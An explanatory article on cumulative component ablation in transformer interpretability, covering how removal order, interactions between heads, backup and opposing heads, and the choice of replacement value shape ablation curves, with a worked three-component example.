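# Order dependence and non-monotonic curves in cumulative component ablation

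## What a cumulative ablation experiment is

Cumulative ablation is an experimental method in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. The experimenter switches off parts of a network one at a time, without switching any back on, and tests after each removal how well the network performs a task. This produces a curve of performance against the number of parts removed. Researchers use such curves as evidence for which parts the task depends on and how much of the network it doesn't need.

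### Components and the running sum

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture of current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. A standard layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

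For ablation, the important thing is how these parts connect. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer as a set of components that all add to one running sum, the residual stream. At each token position the sum starts as the vector for the token itself. Every head and every MLP takes its input from the sum as it stands at that point and adds its output back in. After the last layer, then:

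final sum = token vector + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

A final matrix converts this sum into one number for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

The heads within a layer run in parallel and take no input from one another, but a head in a later layer takes its input from a sum that contains everything the earlier layers wrote. When an experimenter deletes one term from the sum, every later component receives a different input and may produce a different output, within the same pass through the network and without any retraining. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of one such dependence, in which some heads and MLP neurons may erase what earlier layers wrote by adding its negative to the sum. If the experimenter removes the earlier output, the erasing component has nothing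 left to cancel, so its own output changes too. Researchers call such changes self-repair when they restore part of the lost behaviour.

### Switching a component off

A component here is any part of the network that an experimenter can switch off separately, usually an attention head but sometimes an MLP layer, a neuron or a learned feature. Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current input, while the weights stay fixed. The simplest replacement is zero. Another common one is the component's average output over many prompts. The choice of replacement can change the result.

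F(S) denotes the model's score on the task when the components in set S are off, so F(∅) is the intact model's score.

- The **single effect** of a component a is F(∅) − F({a}), the performance lost when a alone is off.
- The **joint effect** of a set S is F(∅) − F(S), the performance lost when the whole set is off together.

The joint effect of ablating a set of heads can differ from the sum of their single effects. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a close relative of ablation, in which the replacement value comes from a contrasting prompt. There, the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects plus an extra term for every pair and every larger group in the set. Measuring heads one at a time, however carefully, does not capture these extra terms.

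In cumulative ablation, the experimenter fixes an order a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and records F({a₁}), then F({a₁, a₂}), then F({a₁, a₂, a₃}), until a chosen number of components is ablated. The series of sets with their scores is called a trajectory. The drop from one point to the next is the marginal effect of the component just ablated. Only the first drop is a single effect, because every later one is measured in a model that already has at least one component ablated.

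### The IOI task

The usual test case is a small grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appeared only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does this, head by head, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider this account the closest thing to ground truth for a realistic language model and the most common benchmark for methods that try to locate important components.

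The score on this task is normally the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. It is positive when "Mary" has the higher logit, zero when the two are equal, and negative when "John" has the higher logit. Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 in the intact model, which gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The logit difference is useful because it changes well before the answer flips. However, it covers only the two names, so it could stay the same even if the model began to give "the" a higher logit than either.

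In Wang and colleagues' account, 26 heads together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. A head's label gives its layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the sentence, here John.

| Role | Heads | Function in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | several, in earlier layers | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and pass on where |
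| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | eight heads | Take over the copying when the name movers are off |

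The heads in the first three rows form a chain. If the S-inhibition heads are off, the name movers still copy a name, but their attention shifts back towards "John", so they copy the correct name less reliably. A head can therefore strongly affect the output without writing any name into it.

The negative name movers are opposing components. They push against the correct answer, so removing one from the intact model raises the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that training may produce such heads because they hedge the prediction, which reduces the penalty when the model is wrong.

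They found the backups by accident while checking for name movers they had overlooked. When they ablated all the known ones at once, the model could still do the task, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search in the ablated model and labelled as backups the eight heads with the largest direct influence on the output. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers even before the ablation. The other four vary (two attend to both names equally, and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses). "Backup" therefore describes what these heads contribute after a removal and doesn't imply that they share a mechanism.

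### The usual plot

To draw the plot, the experimenter first ranks all the components by importance. The ranking may use the single effect, a gradient-based estimate that takes less compute, or a measure unrelated to ablation. The experimenter then removes the components in order, starting with the highest ranked, and plots the number removed on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical axis. A second curve, for removal in random order, helps show whether the damage comes from these components in particular or whether removing any others in the same number would have done as much.

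In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on continuing abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. They fixed several complete rankings of the heads in each model. For each ranking, they set the outputs of the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 heads and so on to zero, in widening steps, until all the heads were ablated. For reference, they used five random orderings of all the heads. Within each random ordering, every ablated set contained the previous one, rather than being drawn afresh at each point.

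One of the rankings ordered heads by their estimated contribution to the correct answer. Removing the first 125 of Llama-3.1-70B's 5,120 heads in that order lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, the level expected from guessing among the four options. Once 12.5% of the heads were off, this order had lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points more than random removal, on average over the 17 models.

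Some researchers add a curve that starts from the bottom of the ranking. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) scored heads by how far they combine information rather than preserve it, then removed them from Gemma3-12B-IT in three orders. Accuracy fell most when the combining heads were removed first and least when the preserving heads were, with random removal in between. This comparison tests the ranking, because the curves should separate this way if the score picks out heads that matter.

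The bottom of a ranking can also include components that work against the behaviour. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a model took a shortcut through names 75.0% of the time at baseline. Ablating the ten top-ranked heads lowered the rate to 66.9% and ablating ten random heads left it at 73.6%, but ablating the ten lowest-ranked heads raised it to 82.5%. A cumulative curve will turn upwards when the ablation reaches heads like these.

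### What people read off the curve

*Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) states the common expectation that accuracy should decline gradually as heads are removed. A collapse after a few removals suggests that those heads matter, a long flat stretch suggests that the heads removed along it are spare, and a slow decline with no obvious break suggests that the function is spread across many heads.

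The belief that most heads are unnecessary goes back to early pruning work by Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019). In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, they found that only 8 of 96 encoder heads in a translation model changed its score significantly when ablated alone, and ablating four of those 8 improved the score. When they removed heads in order, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% of that model's heads, and 40% of those in the language model BERT, before performance dropped sharply.

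How much a flat stretch proves depends on what the ranking measured. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The study ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention patterns matched known regulatory links between genes. It then tested how well the model predicted which genes respond when an experimenter suppresses another gene, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zeroing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads barely changed the score, which fell from 0.704 to 0.701 at most. Kendiukhov interprets this as "distributed redundancy". But zeroing 20 random heads lowered the score to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. A simpler interpretation is that the top-ranked heads contribute little to this task.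 The flat curve can't distinguish this from redundancy, in which other heads take over the work of those removed.

The more general problem behind this is that the curve depends on the chosen order as well as the model. Every order starts with the intact network and, if completed, ends with the same fully ablated one. The order determines how the total loss is distributed across the steps in between, and people interpret those steps.

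*Beyond Head Importance* (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026) shows how much the order of removal can change the curve. They ranked the 384 heads of V-JEPA, a video transformer, by the average loss over thousands of random ablations that included each head. When they removed the lowest-ranked heads first, performance on four video tasks stayed largely unchanged until about half the heads were gone. When they removed the highest-ranked heads first, performance fell rapidly on all four tasks. The first curve alone would suggest that the network can lose many heads with little harm, while the second would suggest that it is fragile. Because they trained a new classifier on the network's output for every condition, both curves show how much task information remained available. A fixed classifier might have failed sooner.

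That caution doesn't apply to the Llama-3.1-70B experiment, because the whole model stayed fixed. With 800 of its 5,120 heads switched off, accuracy was zero when the heads were removed in order of their estimated contribution to the answer, and below 50% in the median random order. It was still 63.5% when Pinier and colleagues ranked the heads by how closely their attention resembled a profile that favours the odd symbol out. The model's accuracy without 800 heads therefore depends on which 800 are removed.

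In the IOI task, the curve depends on the order in which heads are removed. If the backup name movers are removed first, performance may drop only slightly because the regular name movers are still working, so the backups seem redundant. Removing the backups after the regular name movers reduces performance far more, because the backups have by then taken over the copying. Removing the negative name movers while the copying heads still work makes the curve rise.

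## A worked example with three components

The effect of order is easiest to see in a model small enough to list every possible ablation in one table. Suppose a model has three components and its score is a logit difference. A, the primary component, adds 3. B, a backup component, adds 2 when A is off and nothing when A is on. N, an opposing component, subtracts 1 whether A and B are on or off. These components are simplified versions of the name movers, backup name movers and negative name movers of the IOI task, and the numbers are invented.

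| Active | Ablated | Score | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, N | none | 2 | 3 − 1 |
| A, B | N | 3 | 3 |
| A, N | B | 2 | 3 − 1 |
| B, N | A | 1 | 2 − 1 |
| A | B, N | 3 | 3 |
| B | A, N | 2 | 2 |
| N | A, B | −1 | −1 |
| none | A, B, N | 0 | 0 |

### One score for each set

The table defines a function V, where V(S) is the score when the components in the set S are on and all the others are off. V holds the same information as F in the previous section, but F takes the set of ablated components, so V({A, B}) and F({N}) are both 3.

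*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) describes image classifiers this way. It holds each switched-off filter (a unit of an image network) at its mean output over a set of validation images, keeps all the weights fixed and measures the performance of the remaining network. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) does the same for attention heads, with a gate of 1 or 0 on each head. It also subtracts the score of the model with every head off, so the empty set scores zero. This shifts the whole curve up or down but doesn't change the size of any step.

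Each set has only one score, whatever the order of removal, because every measurement is a fresh pass through the network with the same weights, prompts and replacement values. Removing A and B in either order leaves only N active and gives a score of −1. Self-repair doesn't change this, because B responds to the absence of A within each pass. If the experimenter ablates by editing weights, the edits must not carry over from one order to the next. Zhang and colleagues, who zeroed slices of the weight matrices, restored the original weights after each trajectory.

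The losses along any complete order therefore add up to the same total, here 2. Pasechnyuk-Vilensky (2026) proves in *Order-Sensitive Sequential Interventions on Ideal Lattices* that the reverse also holds for sequences of interventions in general. If all orders between the same two endpoints give the same total, then each set has a score, and each step is the difference between two of these scores. Not every process has this property. Pasechnyuk-Vilensky estimated from the log of a reviewing process that, for one pair of reviews, the outcome depended on which arrived first, even though both arrived before the decision.

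### Procedures that break the rule

If a model is retrained between steps, removing the same set of components can give different scores depending on the order. In *Cascaded Multi-Granularity Pruning for On-Device LLM Inference in Industrial IoT* (2026), each pruning stage ends with light fine-tuning, which changes the weights and therefore the importance of the surviving components. In the three-component model, fine-tuning might strengthen B if A is removed first, or A if B is removed first. Once both are off, the remaining weights still reflect the order in which they were removed.

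Recomputing replacement values can have a similar effect. Suppose A is in an earlier layer than B, and the experimenter replaces each head with its average output, measured just before removing it. B's average may depend on whether A is still on, so the constant that replaces B when both heads are off may depend on which head was removed first. Measuring all the averages once, in the intact model, avoids the problem. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice of replacement distribution defines the quantity that the experiment estimates.

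Recomputing the ranking is less disruptive. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) rescores the heads after each removal, on the grounds that the old scores become outdated. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) ablates the 20% of remaining heads with the lowest scores, rescores the rest and repeats. Each set of removed heads still has one score if the weights and replacement values stay fixed, but the order depends on measurements made during the ablation. Re-ranking doesn't require retraining. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) rescores neurons throughout pruning but doesn't change the surviving weights until a final round of fine-tuning. Until then, its pruning follows a single path through a fixed table of scores.

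### The six orders

Three components can be removed in six orders. The table lists the four scores for each order, starting with the intact model's, and the marginal effect of each component.

| Order of removal | Scores | A's effect | B's effect | N's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, N | 2, 1, −1, 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| A, N, B | 2, 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| B, A, N | 2, 2, −1, 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
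| B, N, A | 2, 2, 3, 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| N, A, B | 2, 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| N, B, A | 2, 3, 3, 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

In the first row, the score falls below the floor (the score with everything off) and then recovers. In the last row, the score rises and stays high until only A is left, so the model appears to have two spare components, but B matters once A is off. An experimenter would be most likely to plot these two curves. The single effects of A, B and N are 1, 0 and −1, so the first row removes components from most to least important, and the last row from least to most. Re-ranking the components after every step gives the same two orders.

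The middle columns show how the same loss can be attributed to different components. A's marginal effect is 1 if A is ablated before B and 3 if it is ablated after. B's is 2 if it is ablated after A and 0 if before. N's is −1 throughout. The orders A, B, N and B, A, N differ only in their first two steps. Both start at 2 and reach −1 once A and B are ablated, but the score in between differs because it comes from the model without A in the first order and the model without B in the second. Pasechnyuk-Vilensky shows that swaps of neighbouring steps like this one can turn any order into any other.

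The difference matters when someone uses marginal effects to choose which components to keep. *Unifying Depth and Width Pruning for LLMs via Binary Knapsack Optimization* (2026) does this for language models with a size limit. It values each component by the damage its removal does to a model already missing the components before it in the sequence. It then finds the selection with the highest total value, which is provably optimal for those values, but the values depend on the sequence.

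Suppose the same rule must keep only one of the three components, and damage is measured by the drop in score. The order A, B, N gives values of 1 for A and 2 for B, so the rule keeps B and the model scores 2. The order B, A, N gives 3 for A and 0 for B, so the rule keeps A and the model scores 3. One way to avoid depending on a single order is to average over all of them, as the Shapley value does.

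### Interactions

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the smaller sets inside it don't account for. Let L(S) be the joint effect of ablating S. For A and B:

I(A, B) = L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B) = 3 − 1 − 0 = 2

Losing both costs 2 more than the two single effects would suggest. The pairs A, N and B, N have interactions of 0. For all three components together, the calculation subtracts the single effects and the pair interactions from the joint effect:

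I(A, B, N) = 2 − (1 + 0 − 1) − (2 + 0 + 0) = 0

The general formula is an alternating sum over all the subsets R of a set T, including the empty set, whose joint effect is 0:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) L(R)

Here |T| is the number of components in T. This calculation is called inclusion-exclusion, or the Möbius transform. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show that when a component c is ablated after a set R, its marginal effect is its single effect plus every interaction between c and one or more members of R. This follows because the marginal effect is L(R ∪ {c}) − L(R), and both terms expand into sums of interactions. Every interaction that leaves out c appears in both sums and cancels.

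Ablating A reduces performance by 1 + 0 = 1 after N, but by 1 + 2 = 3 after B. Ablating B after A reduces performance by 0 + 2 = 2. The interaction of 2 always counts towards whichever of A and B is ablated second, so the two columns in the table of orders move in opposite directions.

The same result implies that marginal effects are independent of order exactly when every interaction of two or more components is zero. If all interactions are zero, each component's marginal effect equals its single effect, whatever was removed before it. Conversely, suppose each component has the same marginal effect in every state. The experimenter can reach any set by removing its members one at a time, so the set's joint effect is the sum of its members' single effects. All pair interactions must then be zero, then all triple interactions, and so on for larger sets. Grabisch and Tiwary (2026), in *Polyhedral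 Methods for Cooperative Games*, give the equivalent condition for cooperative games, in which every group of players has a value.

Testing pairs alone can't establish this. If any one of three identical components is enough for a score of 1, removing one or two of them leaves the score at 1, so all the single effects and pair interactions are 0. The triple interaction is 1. All six orders give the same curve, 1, 1, 1, 0, but each component's marginal effect still depends on the order, because removing the last one causes the whole drop. An experimenter who shuffled the order and got the same curve each time could wrongly conclude that there were no interactions.

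Papers use different conventions for interactions, so readers need to check the sign before comparing results. Grabisch and Tiwary's version starts from the empty network and adds components. For A and B it gives V({A, B}) − V({A}) − V({B}) + V(∅) = 3 − 3 − 2 + 0 = −2, which is negative because A and B together add less than the sum of what each adds alone. The size of an interaction can also differ between versions. For the three identical components, this version gives −1 for every pair, while the version based on losses gives 0.

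The interaction between two components can also depend on which others are on. *Faith-Shap* (2022) measures this interaction while a given set of other components is on, using four scores from runs with both components on, each on without the other, and neither on. For A and B the result is −2 whether N is on or off, because the triple interaction is zero. When replacement values come from random samples, Aghilar and colleagues recommend using the same samples for all four scores, so that much of the noise cancels in the subtraction.

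For a small set of real components, it is feasible to measure every combination. Aghilar and colleagues used mean ablation to measure all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the IOI task in GPT-2. They compared the effect of switching each head on across all settings of the other nine. For name mover 9.6, this effect varied by about 1.4 in logit difference, and its sign depended on the setting. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' account have about 67 million combinations, and a single order of removal covers 27 of them.

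*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) estimated interactions from a sample of combinations instead. The researchers zeroed different sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. Interactions, particularly between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation in accuracy in deeper layers than in earlier ones. Taking interactions into account when choosing which heads to keep gave higher test accuracy than using a purely additive model. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so interactions between them must arise in later processing or in the scoring.

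Measuring accuracy can create or hide interactions because accuracy depends on a threshold. Suppose the three-component model counts as right only when its logit difference is above zero. The intact model is right and stays right after A is removed, but it becomes wrong after B is removed and stays wrong after N is removed. The effect of removing A alone is therefore 0 in accuracy, compared with 1 in logit difference, and the recovery after removing N no longer appears.

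### Why a backup alone can't make the score rise

By definition, the score rises at a step exactly when the component removed there has a negative marginal effect in that state. In the order A, N, B, the scores are 2, 1, 2, 0. The rise from 1 to 2 comes from removing N, although it could be mistaken for B taking over from A. B had already taken over at the first step, which is why removing A lowered the score by only 1 instead of 3. Each of the six orders has exactly one rise, which occurs when N is removed.

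Without N, the score no longer rises. Removing A and then B gives 3, 2, 0, and removing B and then A gives 3, 3, 0. Gong and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which the backup replaces the primary's contribution exactly. The score then stays level when either one is removed first and drops when the other is removed. In the intact model, such a backup has the same activation, gradient and effect when removed alone as a component that does nothing.

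The general condition is monotonicity. A function is monotone, in the sense used in *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022), if a larger active set never scores lower than a smaller set contained in it. No removal can then raise the score, however many backups the model has. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three ways for components to combine, all of which are monotone when every input helps:

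| Combination of two inputs | Curve as both are removed |
|---|---|
| OR gate: either input is enough | level, then a drop |
| AND gate: both inputs are needed | a drop, then level |
| ADDER gate: the contributions add up | two drops |

Chen and colleagues say that any circuit can be represented as a combination of these gates. Such a combination could reproduce a rising curve only if at least one input counted against the answer.

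The formula for marginal effects leads to the same conclusion. The interaction between A and B, measured in losses, is positive, so removing one increases the loss from removing the other. Redundancy of this kind can only raise later marginal effects, but the score rises only when a marginal effect is negative.

A component that opposes the answer, like N, has a negative marginal effect from the start. A helpful component can also have one if removing it causes another component to add more than the removed one did. Suppose N is left out and B adds 4 instead of 2 when A is off. The model scores 3 with both on, and removing A raises the score to 4, even though A is worth 3 on its own, because A was suppressing a stronger component. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a survey, suggests that some heads may appear redundant for this reason. Removing N raises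 the score in every order, but removing A raises it only if B is still on. If B is removed first, the scores are 3, 3 and 0.

In a real model, whether a group of components helps or harms performance can depend on what else has been ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small for the heads outside the 26-head IOI circuit, using replacement values from a contrasting prompt. Ablating the outside heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact. It raises the logit difference by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, because the interaction (−2.52) is larger in magnitude than the original effect.

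## Choosing the order, the replacement value and the controls

A cumulative ablation requires choosing the order of removal, the sizes of the removed set at which to measure, the replacement value and the comparisons, and each choice can change the curve. The order also determines most of the compute required, which the table gives in evaluations for 144 heads, the number in GPT-2 small. One evaluation is one run of the model over all the test prompts.

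| Order | Evaluations to choose the order | Evaluations to draw the full curve |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, by single effect | 144 | 144 |
| Fixed, by a score that needs no ablation | 0 | 144 |
| A fixed order reversed | 0 more | 144 |
| Greedy, re-ranked after each removal | 10,440 | included |
| Random | 0 | 144 for each order |

### Fixed rankings

To rank heads by single effect, the experimenter ablates each one alone and sorts them by the performance lost. This takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it measures each head's effect only while all the others are intact. A backup head has little effect in that condition, so it ranks near the bottom, among heads that do nothing.

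The ranking also depends on the score. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, zeroed each of 128 heads in a vision model trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The test images were variants of the Kanizsa square, in which notched discs make people see edges that aren't drawn. Two measures of whether the model put the missing edges in the right place ranked the heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.92. A measure of edge strength gave a very different ranking, which correlated with the other two at 0.28 and 0.23. It therefore makes sense to rank heads by the score that the curve will show.

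In large models, even one evaluation per head can take too much compute. Pinier and colleagues used a gradient-based estimate for most of their 17 models. They took prompts with a scrambled pattern and estimated how much the probability of the right answer would rise if one head's output returned to its normal average. The estimate multiplies the change in the head's output by the gradient of that probability, so a single backward pass covers all the heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, the estimated and measured rankings shared 95% of their top 20 heads and 91% of their top 150, but their rank correlation over all the heads was only 0.60. The estimate identifies the most important heads well but orders the rest much less reliably. This matters most for a reversed order, which begins with the heads that the estimate ranks least reliably.

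A ranking can also come from a score that involves no intervention. Zhang and colleagues recorded the size of each head's output while a model answered ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They scored heads by how these sizes varied together from one generated token to the next. Ablation then tests the score independently. If heads are instead ranked by the effect of removing each one alone, the first removal is expected to hurt performance, because the experimenter chose the head whose removal hurt it most.

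Reversing the ablation order takes no extra planning, but a curve from a random order is also needed to tell which end of the ranking is unusual. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the random curve lay between the other two, so both ends of their ranking differed from the average.

Pinier and colleagues compared five fixed rankings with random removal. The table shows the largest extra loss of accuracy for each ranking, averaged over the 17 models.

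| Heads ranked by | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated contribution to the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Representation of the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to human brain recordings | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Attention to the odd symbol out | at most 0.3 points | not applicable |

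Ablating heads in the order given by the last ranking usually did less damage than ablating them at random, and the difference was 14 points when 30% of the heads were ablated. A head's attention can closely match a description even if the head contributes little to the answer.

### Greedy orders

To build a greedy order, the experimenter measures every remaining component again after each removal. Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) did this in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, using an image classifier that also has 144 heads. At each step they switched off each remaining head on its own and scored the model, then permanently removed the head whose absence left the highest score. Removing all 144 heads this way takes 144 + 143 + … + 1 = 10,440 evaluations. They stopped after 48 heads, which takes 5,784. Removing all 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B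 would take about 13 million.

Without retraining, the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.7% to 73.6%. Removing the same number of heads by a gradient-based score lowered it to 66.5%. Re-ranking alone can't explain this gap, because the gradient method had to remove the same number of heads from every layer and also recomputed its scores once per layer. Only about a quarter of the heads selected by the two methods were the same.

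Greedy selection doesn't guarantee the best final set either. In their main version, Gabetni and colleagues maximised the average of accuracy and the ability to recognise unfamiliar kinds of image. When they selected for accuracy alone, they reached 73.4% accuracy, slightly below the 73.6% of the main version. The difference is small enough to be chance, but selecting for accuracy alone showed no advantage.

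The direction of a greedy order should depend on the purpose. Removing the least damaging component first, as Gabetni and colleagues did, leaves a small set that can still do the task. Removing the most damaging component first aims to destroy the behaviour with the fewest removals. In the IOI task, this second direction should move the backup name movers up the order as soon as the regular name movers have been removed, because the backups' marginal effects have risen by then. A fixed ranking keeps the backups in the positions given by their effects when each is removed alone.

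However, a greedy search evaluates only one removal at a time. Suppose two heads can each do the same job alone. While both are on, removing either has no effect, so a most-damaging-first search will skip them as long as any other head has a measurable effect, even though removing both might destroy the behaviour in two steps.

### Random orders and the grid

The experimenter can draw random sets of increasing size either by shuffling the components once and removing them in that order, which gives a nested trajectory, or by drawing a fresh set at every size. Both methods give the same expected score at each size, because the first 20 heads of a shuffled list are a random set of 20.

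If the score rises between 20 and 32 heads in a nested trajectory, then removing the additional 12 heads improved it. With freshly drawn sets, the 32 heads need not include the original 20, so the score may rise only because the second draw missed an important head. Fresh sets are therefore a poor reference for studying turns in the curve.

Nesting makes the points on a trajectory depend on each other. If a shuffled order removes a vital head at the third step, every later point on that trajectory also lacks that head. Five nested trajectories with 19 points each therefore give five independent samples, not 95.

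Plotting each trajectory separately is also important, because an average can hide every rise. In the three-component model of the previous section, the score rises exactly once in each of the six orders. The average score across orders never rises: it is 2, 2, 1.33 and 0 after zero, one, two and three components are ablated.

The grid is the list of sizes at which the experimenter measures the score. For Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues used 19 sizes, most of them about 1.6 times the one before. The grid starts with a single head and ends with 2,000, 3,200 and all 5,120. This widening grid puts most measurements at small sizes, where a good ranking should have its effect. A similar grid for 144 heads would have only 12 points, and five random orders would take 56 evaluations, since they all share the last point.

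The drawback is poor resolution later on. Nothing is measured between 3,200 and 5,120 heads, a range that contains 37.5% of the heads in Llama-3.1-70B, so the curve would not show a recovery there. In the toy model, removing A, N and B in that order gives 2, 1, 2, 0, but a grid that skips the third measurement gives 2, 1, 0, which looks like a steady decline.

A coarse grid also limits where a peak can appear. Pinier and colleagues drew straight lines between measured points before averaging over models, and a straight line between two points can't peak between them. Two of the peaks in the table above, at 15.5% and 24.5%, are very close to grid points for a model with 5,120 heads (800 and 1,250 heads). The true peaks could be some way to either side.

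With 144 heads, it is simplest to measure after every removal. In a larger model, the experimenter can start with widely spaced measurements and add more wherever the curve changes direction or stays flat. This is valid as long as the weights, prompts and replacement values stay fixed.

### Replacement values

Zero ablation has a simple argument in its favour, which Gabetni and colleagues spell out. The attention output of a layer is a sum with one term for each head:

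layer output = Z₁W₁ + Z₂W₂ + … + Z_H W_H (plus a constant)

Z is what a head computes from the current input, and W is the block of weights that writes Z into the residual stream. Setting a head's W to zero tests complete removal, because it deletes that head's entire term and leaves the other heads' terms in the layer unchanged. It is also easy to reverse.

The objection to zero ablation is that it gives later components an input they never received in training. Many heads write something similar on every prompt, and the rest of the network has adapted to it. Deleting this constant part can push later activations outside their normal range, and the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the information the head carried.

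Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of the information the head's output carried about the current prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or process it unlike any training input.

The main alternatives to zero try to limit spoofing:

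- **Mean ablation** uses the head's average output, which keeps the constant part but may be a value that the head never produces.
- **Resampled ablation** uses the head's output on another prompt, drawn at random. The value is realistic, but it carries information about the wrong prompt. A name mover's output from a sentence about Tom would promote "Tom".
- **Counterfactual ablation** uses the output on a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. It disturbs the model less, but someone has to design the matching prompts for each task. The replacement also still depends on the input, so it may reveal part of what the ablation should hide.
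- **Optimal ablation**, Li and Janson's own proposal, uses the constant that does the least damage. They find it by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

The choice of replacement value can reverse a ranking. Suppose head C writes the same vector on every prompt, and the logit difference falls by 2 when C's output is set to zero. Head D copies the correct name, which adds 1 to the logit difference, and its average output favours no name. Zero ablation gives effects of 2 for C and 1 for D, so C ranks first. Mean ablation leaves C's output unchanged, so C's effect is 0 while D's is still 1, and D ranks first.

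Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time on the IOI task, using several replacement values, to measure how much the component rankings differ. The middle column of the table compares each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation. For the median component, the last column shows the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method.

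| Replacement value | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.59 | 11% |
| Mean | 0.83 | 33% |
| Resampled | 0.83 | 18% |
| Optimal | 0.91 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 89% |

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, so it can't do more damage than zero, mean or resampled ablation. Like any replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt, those methods use either one constant or a random mixture of constants. A mixture does the average of the damage its constants do, which can't be less than the damage from the best constant. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond the optimal amount is spoofing. On that definition, spoofing accounts for nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation of the median component.

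Whether to accept this depends on what counts as a head's contribution. If the network relies on a constant that the head supplies, supplying it is part of what the head does, yet optimal ablation leaves that constant in place. Zero ablation is better for testing how much of the network someone could delete, and mean or optimal ablation is better for finding which heads carry information about the prompt.

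Li and Janson's measure of damage also differs from the logit difference. They measure the distance between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's, so removing a component that opposes the correct answer counts as damage even when the answer improves.

Optimal constants are harder to use in cumulative ablation, because the best constant for one head depends on which other heads are off. Li and Janson consider it intractable to re-optimise the constants for every candidate set in a search, which rules out a greedy order. Re-optimising is possible on a single fixed trajectory, but requires one optimisation per point. Optimising only the newest constant and keeping the earlier ones takes less computation, but it makes the constants depend on the order, as recomputed averages do.

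For most experiments, a reasonable approach is to measure the means once in the intact model, then ablate the heads in the same order with both zero and mean replacement. If a plateau or recovery appears in only one of the curves, it depends on the replacement value and isn't a finding about the heads alone. With resampled values, it helps to keep the same substitute prompts at every point, so that a change of prompts can't cause a step in the curve.

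### Ablating a frozen model or retraining it

Ablation keeps the remaining weights fixed, so it measures what the trained network depends on. Retraining after a removal tests whether the network can learn to work without the removed part, and the two results can be very different, as they were for Gabetni and colleagues' classifier.

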